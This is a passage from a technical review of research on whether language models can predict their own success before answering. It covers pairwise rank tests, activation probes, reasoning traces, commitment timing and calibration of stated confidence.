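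4. Calculate how far the two differences rise and fall together across the questions, using Kendall's τ-b. This is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with a correction for ties.
5. Repeat for all pairs of models, and compare the values of τ with those from shuffled data.

A positive τ means that when A is more confident than B, A tends to do better. Suppose that out of 100 questions, only A answers "yes" to 20 and only B answers "yes" to another 20. On the 20 where only A is confident, A alone succeeds on 6, B alone succeeds on 2, and the models have the same result on 12. These counts are reversed for the 20 where only B is confident. On the other 60 questions, each model succeeds alone on 12. τ is then 0.18.

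The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics problems. With the totals in the example, a τ of 0.037 would mean that when exactly one model is confident and exactly one succeeds, the confident model is the successful one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A breakdown of the covariance, a simpler measure of association, explains why the values can be so low even if every model predicts its own success fairly well. If P stands for results and C for forecasts,

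cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B) − cov(P_A, C_B) − cov(P_B, C_A)

The two positive terms measure how well each model predicts itself, and the two negative terms measure how well each predicts the other. If each model's forecasts fit the other's results as well as they fit its own, the terms cancel. The test of how models judge their own answers had the same structure.

To see how much cancelled, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping each forecast attached to its result. After shuffling, a model's forecasts still predict its own results but no longer predict other models' results. On every benchmark except the easier mathematics problems, τ was much lower in the real data than in the shuffled data, so they conclude that almost all of the models' predictive ability is shared. Some of this drop would occur even if the models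 had genuine self-knowledge, because models tend to succeed on the same questions, and a forecast that is accurate for one model will therefore fit the others to some extent.

Controlling for differences in ability provides a more decisive test. A strong model and a weak one could judge the difficulty of questions in the same way, with only the strong one predicting that it can answer the hard ones. The strong model would then be both more confident and more successful on those questions, so τ would be positive even if neither model's forecasts reflected its particular strengths. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, τ fell to zero on every benchmark except the easier mathematics problems.

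### The mathematics exception

On the easier mathematics problems, the average τ was 0.072, and it stayed about the same among models of similar accuracy. A model's forecasts seemed to reflect which problems it could solve better than its peers.

The pattern came almost entirely from pairs in which developers had trained only one model to reason at length, where the median τ was 0.129. When both models in a pair were reasoning models, or neither was, the relationship was not statistically significant. Moran and Whiting read the explanations that came with the forecasts and found that reasoning models were often just solving the problem, although the prompt had asked only whether they could.

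They counted such cases with a simple detector that checked for five features, including phrases such as "which gives", mathematical notation and numbered steps. An explanation with at least three of these was classified as an attempted solution. Nobody had labelled the explanations independently, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups of models was large.

A model that works out a solution and then says it can solve the problem is judging a draft answer. That may be the most sensible way to respond, but it doesn't show that the model could have predicted its success from the question alone. Judging a draft also explains why the effect disappears when both models reason, because both then base their forecasts on an attempt and neither has an advantage.

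### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no forecast leaves out how confident a model is. Two models that would put their chances of answering correctly at 0.95 and 0.60 both forecast "yes", and the pairwise test counts this as a tie. The model-specific part of the 2022 forecasts was small enough to be lost this way. If A's forecast for a question was 0.46 and B's was 0.41, a cut-off of 0.5 would turn both into "no", although A's was correctly the higher of the two.

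Moran and Whiting made this choice because some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, and a written "80%" may mean different things for different models. They acknowledge that a single answer at temperature 0 can hide a marginal preference. To reduce this problem, they asked one or two typical models for each set of questions to make the same forecast 20 times at a higher temperature, and used the share of "yes" answers as a graded forecast. They compared this with the average of all the models' single forecasts, and with a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the question and in the model's explanation of its forecast. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting the typical model's success.

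| Questions | Model | Its own forecasts | All models' forecasts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Legal contracts | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
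| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The models' pooled forecasts predicted a model's success better than its own forecasts did in six of the seven cases, and about equally well in the other. This fits the difficulty explanation, but pooling also averages out random errors in individual forecasts, which would help even if each model had some private information. A stricter test would add a model's own forecast to the pooled one and check whether the prediction improves.

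Pooling also works for predicting other kinds of behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would act in tests of traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the question included the specific test item, the other models' combined answers predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did.

On legal contracts, Gemini Flash's forecasts were no better than guessing, but the classifier predicted the model's success from the wording of the question and of the model's explanations, with an AUROC of 0.788. On all six sets of questions, longer explanations went with more failures. The classifier had learned from graded answers, which Gemini Flash had not seen, so the model may have had no way to connect hesitation in its explanations with failure. A null result for yes-or-no forecasts therefore doesn't mean that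 models produce no useful information about their chances of success.

A model may also set its threshold for "yes" too high. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the US economy, such as past share prices, and let them mark each answer as known or a guess. GPT-5 was right about 76% of the facts but marked only 38% as known. It was right about 61% of those it marked as guesses. If these figures cover the same facts, it was right about nearly everything it marked as known. Its labels separated its most reliable answers from the rest but greatly understated how much it knew. The models gave these labels together with their answers, so the labels are not pure forecasts, but any forecast with only two options could have the same problem.

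### What training teaches a model to forecast

Training avoids some of these limits by giving models a graded output and feedback on their results. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models to forecast their success on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a small set of new parameters to each model and a probe that read the forecast from its final activations. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions.

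Before training, the models' written forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with their success rates. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from the change of format, since the earlier forecasts were written numbers and the later ones were the output of a probe. But the trained forecasts were clearly good, and the researchers then asked what the forecasts measured.

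One candidate was the success rate itself. The other was the output consistency of the model's answers. If H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over M options, then

output consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

The two measures usually agree for a model that knows a subject well, because it puts most of its probability on the right option. They disagree when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose three models answer the question about the third president, with four options that include Jefferson and Monroe.

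| Model | Probability of Jefferson (right) | Probability of Monroe (wrong) | Success rate | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A forecast that tracks output consistency would be equally high for the first two models, although one nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails. It would be lowest for the model whose answers vary most, even though that model succeeds far more often than the one that nearly always fails.

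The trained models made this mistake on medical questions. Qwen3.5 9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its output consistency (0.94) than with its success rate (0.81). They were high both for questions it nearly always got right and for many it nearly always got wrong, and they never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing. On arithmetic, the forecasts correlated more strongly with success rate (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

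Similarity to the training questions seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from new specialities. When models were trained on arithmetic, their forecasts tracked their success rate on new arithmetic questions but tracked output consistency on science or medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, forecasts were closer to output consistency and further from the success rate when the question was less like the training questions. Models also learned to track output consistency early in training, and the success rate only later.

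Forecasts based on output consistency can mislead people who use them to decide when to trust a model. If 90 of 100 consistent answers are right in a familiar field and 60 of 100 are right in an unfamiliar one, the forecast will be about the same in both, even though a warning would be most useful in the unfamiliar field.

### First-person and third-person forecasts

Yax and colleagues call tracking output consistency a form of "first-person" metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They call tracking the success rate "third-person", because the model has learned how well it does on certain topics, as an observer could from examples.

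"Third-person" is a good description of forecasts that depend on a record of a model's earlier attempts, because others can use the record too. But it matters which model the record comes from. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that looking up a model's own earlier attempts improved estimates of whether a new attempt had succeeded, while looking up another model's attempts did not provide the same information.

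The "first-person" label is harder to justify. Output consistency does belong to the individual model, unlike the question's difficulty, and some evidence also suggests that the forecast involves more than reading the final output. When the researchers put the probe in the middle of the network, forecasts still tracked output consistency but largely stopped tracking the success rate. However, an outsider who can see the probabilities of the options can calculate output consistency exactly, as the researchers did. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so the forecaster was a modified copy of the model whose success it predicted.

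The experiment doesn't settle the matter because each model learned to predict only its own success. Nobody knows whether Llama could have learned to predict Qwen's output consistency as well as Qwen did. The 2022 experiment with two models and two records made that kind of comparison for success, and found an advantage for self-prediction in only one of the two cases.

Output consistency may also depend on difficulty more than the label suggests. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave two sets of competition mathematics problems to eight models. For four models on each set, they measured how much the model's answers to each problem varied and compared this with the share of the other models that got the problem wrong. Answers varied more on problems that more of the other models got wrong, with a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation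 was still between 0.40 and 0.48 on problems that the model being measured had got right, so models failing on the same problems does not fully explain it. A forecast based only on a model's own consistency would therefore still look partly like an estimate of general difficulty.

### Hard for people and hard for models

Difficulty can also mean difficulty for people, which a model might learn about from textbooks or discussions of exams. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) separated this from difficulty for the model using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which have difficulty scores based on many students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict the share of the model's own sampled answers that were correct. Both sets used models' activations before the first word of the answer.

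The probes could predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate, but they predicted human difficulty much better. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which has three settings for how much it reasons, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 at the lowest setting to 0.40 at the highest, while the correlation with human difficulty hardly changed.

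Label quality may explain part of the gap. The human scores are based on many students, but the researchers sampled only five answers per problem from GPT-OSS, so its estimated success rate could take only six values. A probe can't match noisy labels perfectly even if the activations contain the exact success rate.

The two sets of probes nevertheless measured different things. As GPT-OSS reasoned more, its predicted success became less closely related to human difficulty. At every setting, these predictions also identified the problems GPT-OSS would get wrong better than the students' score did. A forecast read from a model's activations is therefore not just a measure of how hard people find the question.

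A forecast that differs from human difficulty could still reflect difficulty for language models in general, because models can resemble each other more than they resemble students. On two sets of mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues found correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 between human difficulty and the share of models that failed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes only to predict the success of the model that supplied the activations, so their experiment can't distinguish difficulty for that model from difficulty for models in general.

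### Misjudging one's overall ability

A model can forecast its success well only if it has roughly accurate estimates of both the question's difficulty and its own ability. In the formula at the start of this section, suppose a model has an ability of 3 but estimates it at 1. For a question with a difficulty of 2, its true chance of success is 73%, but it forecasts 27%. For an easier question with a difficulty of 0, the true chance is 95% and the forecast is 73%. The forecasts still rank the questions correctly, so the AUROC is unaffected, but every forecast is too low.

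Current frontier models seem to make this kind of error. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

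Without a system prompt, the models also couldn't identify their own version. Variengien then let them search the web and write code to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models that inferred from the end date of their training data that they must be a more recent release. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments come mainly from text about earlier, weaker models, rather than from solving hard problems in training.

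These are quick experiments, and a model's estimate of its own ability on an unfamiliar index is not a forecast about a particular question. A model could underrate itself on the index and still recognise that it can solve a given problem. But if models base their forecasts on a shared sense of difficulty, then to turn that difficulty into a probability they must also estimate their own ability, and two models that should be far apart in ability gave almost the same estimate.

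### How much is specific to the model

The best evidence that a forecast is partly specific to the model comes from activations rather than from models' text output. On factual questions that only one of two models answered correctly, Ashuach and colleagues found that probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's.

Using a model's own activations gave a small advantage, which closed 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. In one version of the test, on trivia questions where the models disagreed, probes on Gemma 2 9B's own activations had an average AUROC of about 0.53 over all layers, compared with about 0.50 for the best probes on another model's activations. At the best layer, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.48.

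The comparison may put the outside model at a slight disadvantage. On these questions it fails whenever the first model succeeds, so any sign of its own success in its activations would predict the opposite of the first model's result. But this disadvantage exists only if the outside model's activations contain information about its own success. Either way, activations contain information specific to the model they come from.

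This information was absent in the early layers, emerged between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew stronger in later layers, as one would expect if it came from memory. In mathematics, the model's own activations had no advantage at any depth, and on one set of school-level problems the outside models' activations worked better. Any model can extract the steps a mathematics problem requires from its text, but whether a model knows a fact depends on what it happened to learn, which another model can't determine from the question.

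The 2022 result fits this account, since models A and B differed only in their training data and the questions were trivia. Forecasts of factual recall thus seem to depend mostly on a question's general difficulty and slightly on what the particular model has learned. Training or a probe can reveal the model-specific part, but Moran and Whiting found no sign of it in yes-or-no forecasts, even from much more capable models. Nobody has yet run the activation test on models of that size, so larger models may still contain more of this information than their forecasts show.

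## Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace before their final answer. For these models, "before answering" could mean before the trace or before the final answer, and the trace may contain several answers. Suppose someone asks a reasoning model how likely it is to get 17 × 24 right. In its trace, the model may multiply the numbers, get 408, check the result and then reply "99%". That 99% is a judgement of an answer the model already has, not a forecast. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models did this on easier mathematics problems.

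### Four moments

A researcher could ask for a probability, or read one from the model's activations, at four moments:

1. After the question, the model has written nothing. A probability at this point is a forecast, although the model may already have computed part of an answer.
2. During the trace, the model has written some working but no answer. The probability can now depend on how this particular attempt is going.
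3. When the model has settled on an answer internally, it strongly favours one answer that it hasn't yet written. The probability can depend on which answer that is.
4. After the model has written its answer, the probability is an answer judgement.

A long trace can pass through these stages more than once, because a model may reach an answer, reject it and start again.

### Signs of success during the trace

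In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about correctness in the reasoning traces of six open-weight models. They split each trace where the model changed course, which they detected from words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another model marked the intermediate answer in each part as right or wrong, and they trained probes to predict these marks from the activations at the end of the part. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes trained on the two easier mathematics sets had lower AUROCs on the logic puzzles, 0.56 and 0.63.

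Most of these results concern answers the model had already written, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the probe at earlier points on one mathematics set. Its best accuracy there was 79%. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning trace, and 5 points lower just before the end of the part. Some of these early predictions may still have come after the model first gave the answer, because later parts of a trace can recheck an answer from an earlier part.

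In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to rule out this problem by reading only the start of the trace. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it logic questions that listed a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

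An earlier version of the experiment used everything the model wrote before its "FINAL ANSWER" line. Kirin checked 1,557 of those responses and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the test couldn't distinguish a forecast from a check of an existing answer.

For the new test, Kirin wrote a detector for stated answers. It flagged phrases such as "the answer is C" and "the statement is True", options given after the final-answer marker, and the question's own statement when it followed a word such as "therefore". Kirin finalized these rules before generating the data. The cut-off was 48 tokens, the longest opening passage in which at least 75% of the training responses stated no answer.

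This left 412 test responses with no answer in the first 48 tokens, only 45 of which ended in a wrong answer. A probe on the activations predicted which responses would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Because so few answers were wrong, the size of this advantage is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.37). The detector missed stated answers in 15 responses because of their formatting, but excluding those responses left the advantage about the same.

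Difficulty explains much of the result. Prompt length and the number of proof steps predicted success with an AUROC of 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities and simple facts about the question did as well as the probe, with AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.683. Adding the probe to this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

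Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong responses to the same question. A forecast based on the question alone would give both responses the same score, so it could do no better than chance. The probe gave the right response a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so its score reflected something about the individual attempt beyond the model's success rate on the question.

The probe may have been detecting how early a response stated its answer. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, it did well when the wrong response was the first to state its answer (76%) but not otherwise (52%). A simple classifier given only the question and the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text itself contained much of the information. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and in another version of the model.

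### When the model settles on an answer

A model's answer may be fixed before any of it appears in the text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, as it filled in short templates. In one task, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. It wrote two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of "yes" or "no".

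At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how likely the model would be to write each verdict if it had to do so immediately:

δ = log P("yes" verdict) − log P("no" verdict)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability shared between the two verdicts, and a δ of −2 means the same for "no". Commitment is the first token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of the model's eventual verdict and after which δ never changes sign. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and the point at which a program can read the verdict.

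The average lead was 17 to 31 tokens across the four versions of the task, in responses of about 37 to 54 tokens. In a replication with stricter formatting, it was 3.5 to 14 tokens. Some of this lead is unsurprising, because the template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before its verdict, so a person reading along would also know the verdict a few tokens early.

In a task that asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model got 10 of 64 questions wrong. In 8 of those 10 cases, it had committed to the wrong verdict, on average 19 tokens before writing it. This suggests that δ measures which verdict the model prefers rather than which one is true. The preference was weaker on average for these wrong verdicts than for right ones, so its strength may still help predict correctness, but eight cases are too few to establish this.

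Commitment is also easier to identify afterwards than as it happens. In the odd-or-even tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that treated the model as committed once δ was large and had kept the same sign for three tokens. The verdict the model favoured at that point matched its final verdict only about 52% of the time, because its early preferences often reversed. In the replication, however, rules tuned on other responses matched at least 89% of the verdicts.

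In Kirin's data, the activations held some information about whether an attempt would succeed before a probe could tell which answer it would reach. When two responses to the same question ended in different options, a probe on the first 48 tokens matched each response to its option 54% of the time, no better than chance. This is some evidence that information about success can appear before a model settles on an answer, though a different probe might have detected the answer that early.

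### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Reasoning models' stated confidence in answers they have already given is often better calibrated than that of models that don't reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count may be wrong, because the results list identical scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3.

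The researchers cut reasoning traces off at every tenth of their length and made the model answer and rate its confidence, to see how confidence changes during reasoning. Calibration improved steadily along the trace in reasoning models but not in non-reasoning models. Because the model had to answer at every cut, all of these ratings are judgements of an answer already given, even when the model had none of the trace.

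They then edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to find out which parts helped. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

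Removing the passages in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference, while removing its exploration of other answers did much more damage. The model seems to have improved its confidence estimates mainly by reconsidering the question, much as people can find out what they believe by looking at the facts.

More reasoning doesn't always help. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" brought no reliable improvement. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on one dataset rose from 6% to 21% as its reasoning limit increased from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model was predicting how confident experts were in scientific statements, not judging its own answers.

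*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is always zero, so ECE is the average confidence. The models became more confident in their mistakes, but this doesn't show that their calibration got worse overall.

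In one trace from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the model grew more confident in a wrong answer as it reasoned, moving from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered confidence and improved calibration on tasks with several solutions. Reasoning may improve calibration when it brings up alternatives and worsen it when it only gathers support for one answer.

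Reasoning models also use a narrow range of confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. Training with rewards for good calibration only partly fixed this, because a model learns only from the values it tries. In their analysis, the training signal for a confidence value c is

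signal(c) = probability of stating c × [reward for c − average reward]

If a model almost never says "30%", training does little to make it say so more often, even when 30% would be the best estimate. After such training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on a wider range of values. The target for each answer was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that answer, scored as 1 or 0. If a model names the third president correctly 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for "Jefferson" and 0.3 for "Monroe". A model that hit these targets exactly would therefore be giving neither a forecast of its success on the question nor a judgement of the particular answer.

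Stated confidence may also reflect whether a model will keep its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later let them keep each answer or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that didn't reason, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. "Commitment" here means keeping a finished answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues used it for a preference that forms before the answer appears. In both cases, a strong signal of commitment can accompany a wrong answer.

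### How a trace sways the judge

A reasoning trace usually supports the answer it reaches, and this can influence whoever judges that answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to accept or reject answers with and without the traces that led to them. The judges had to reply without reasoning first. The table shows the results for factual questions answered by Qwen3 8B, which got 23.2% of them right.

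| Judge | Right answers accepted, without trace | Right answers accepted, with trace | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

Seeing the reasoning trace led Qwen3 8B to accept most of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the trace to find mistakes, but also rejected many more right answers. The chance that an accepted answer was right fell from 34% to 25% for Qwen3 8B and rose from 49% to 69% for Claude. When the traces came from DeepSeek V3.1, which writes more convincing ones, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers.

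The judges' verdicts depended on how the trace read as well as on its argument. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the trace, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Qwen3 8B accepted 91% of answers without these statements, 61% with them at the start of the trace, and 86% with them at the end.

They also had models judge their own answers immediately after giving them, and compared those judgments with the ones the same models made as outsiders to the same kind of answer.

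| Model | Accepts own answers | Accepts as outsider, with trace | Accepts as outsider, without trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

The models judged their own answers much as they did when judging as outsiders who could see the reasoning trace. For the two smaller models, seeing the trace mattered far more than having written it. The models were also no more accurate when judging their own work. Qwen3 8B was right about its own answers 63.2% of the time, and Qwen3 14B, reading the same answers and traces, was right 63.7% of the time. This is further evidence that models have no special advantage in judging their own answers, although all three models belong to the same family.

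### How to measure a true forecast

An experiment that asks a reasoning model to forecast its success rate must specify whether the model will answer with or without a reasoning trace, because it may succeed far more often with one. The experiment must also keep the model from basing its forecast on a draft answer.

The most direct approach is to ask for the forecast before the reasoning trace begins. Finlay and colleagues train models to write a forecast, reason, answer, and then judge the answer. Researchers can also keep a model from reasoning without retraining it. One method in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) asks the model whether a problem needs slow thinking, then inserts an empty reasoning section and the start of the reply, so the model has to give its verdict next.

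Forbidding the trace doesn't stop the model from computing an answer internally, especially to an easy question such as 17 × 24. It also puts a reasoning model in an unfamiliar situation, so a poor forecast might come from the format rather than a lack of information. A poor forecast can also come from failed training. When Finlay and colleagues trained the forecast together with everything else from the start, it collapsed to a handful of values, so they had to train it first. In a comparison method with only a forecast before the trace, the AUROC on mathematics problems was 0.681 for a 7-billion-parameter model but 0.508 for one with 30 billion. The larger model's forecasts were nearly constant, but it may still have had information about its chances.

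Alternatively, researchers can let the model reason and discard any forecast whose trace contains an attempted solution. This depends on a detector that catches every attempt, and Kirin's missed some. A detector that reads the text also can't catch an answer that the model has settled on but not written. Discarding traces changes the sample too, since the remaining questions may be those on which the model was slow to reach an answer. Researchers also can't rely on expressions of doubt. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models, found that admissions of uncertainty often didn't predict whether the answer was right, and sometimes were associated with wrong answers.

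Probes at the end of the question don't use the reasoning trace, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found that they predicted success less well when the model reasoned for longer. These probes also show only what information is available, which the model might not use in a forecast.

Repeated sampling could test, without a detector, whether a model's forecast depends only on the question. A researcher would ask for the same forecast many times, let the model continue to an answer each time, and compare the forecasts for a single question. If they depend only on the question, they should not tend to be higher before right answers than before wrong ones. If they are, the model is using something from the individual attempt. The check works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and it can't detect a draft that is the same every time.

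## The two judgements compared, in models and in people

A forecast covers every answer a model might give, while an answer judgement concerns only one. Researchers can compare them only if both predict the same thing, such as whether one sampled answer is right. This puts the forecast at a disadvantage, because a 60% success rate doesn't determine whether a particular answer is right.

### The best possible scores

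Suppose a model's success rate on a question is s and its forecast is f. With probability s the sampled answer is right, and the squared error is (1 − f)². Otherwise the answer is wrong, and the squared error is f². The expected squared error is therefore

s(1 − f)² + (1 − s)f² = (f − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term is zero if f equals s, but no forecast can remove the second, so even a perfect forecast has an expected error of s(1 − s). A perfect judge gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, so its error is zero.

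For a question with a success rate of 0.9, the perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09. For one with a success rate of 0.5, the error is 0.25. Over equal numbers of both, the average is 0.17. A forecaster that knew only the model's overall accuracy would always predict 0.7 and have an average error of 0.21. Knowing each question's success rate therefore reduces the error by 0.04, and knowing which answers are right removes the remaining 0.17.

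The gap also appears in AUROC, which is 0.74 for the perfect forecast on these questions and 1 for the perfect judge. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of 0 despite the gap.

The gap disappears if the model always gives the same answer to a question. The success rate s is then either 0 or 1, so s(1 − s) is zero and a perfect forecast is as good as a perfect judgement. The identity linking the two measures still holds, but there is only one judgement to average.

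Even when a model always gives the same answer to a question, its actual forecast can be less accurate than its later judgement. The answer to 17 × 24 follows from the question, but a model that hasn't done the multiplication may not be able to tell whether it will get it right. Any advantage the judgement has in this case comes from computation the model does while answering or while reading its answer.

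### Before and after on the same questions

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logical and common-sense reasoning, and mathematics. Each model was first told not to solve the problem yet, but to state the percentage chance that it would solve it. It then received the problem again, answered it, and afterwards stated the percentage chance that its answer was right.

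| Models | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
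| Five open models (average) | Factual | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Five open models (average) | Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Five open models (average) | Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

If we count the open models separately, AUROC was higher after answering in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject. The exception was Claude on logic, where AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Most of the gains were small, between 0.01 and 0.08. Many were no larger than the variation between Kale's repeated runs, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

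Kale concludes that answering helps most in mathematics, but this conclusion depends on one model, Claude. Claude's forecasts of its success in mathematics were no better than guessing, and its AUROC rose by 0.29 after it answered. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03, and the open models gained about 0.03 in mathematics, less than the 0.05 they gained on factual questions.

All the models answered at temperature 0, so the improvement can't come from learning which of several possible answers the model sampled. It must come from the extra computation, or from the models being better at expressing their confidence after answering.

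The calibration figures need more caution than the AUROCs because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of each set. Suppose a model forecasts 0.9 for each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so its calibration is perfect. If a researcher keeps all 100 wrong answers but only 186 of the right ones, accuracy falls to 65% and the ECE rises to 0.25. Such selection can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident both before and after answering. It doesn't affect AUROC in the same way, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

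### Learning a forecast from a later judgement

Kale also trained probes on the open models' activations at the end of each of the two confidence prompts. Like the stated percentages, the probes did better after the answer than before it. Kale then tried to bring some of the later advantage forward with a method called future confidence distillation:

1. Train a probe on the activations after the answer to predict whether the answer is right.
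2. Record the probability that this probe gives for each training question.
3. Train a second predictor to reproduce these probabilities from the activations before the answer.
4. On new questions, use only the second predictor, so that the model doesn't have to answer first.

The table gives average AUROCs for the five open models.

| Questions | Stated before | Stated after | Probe before | Distilled predictor | Probe after |
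|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
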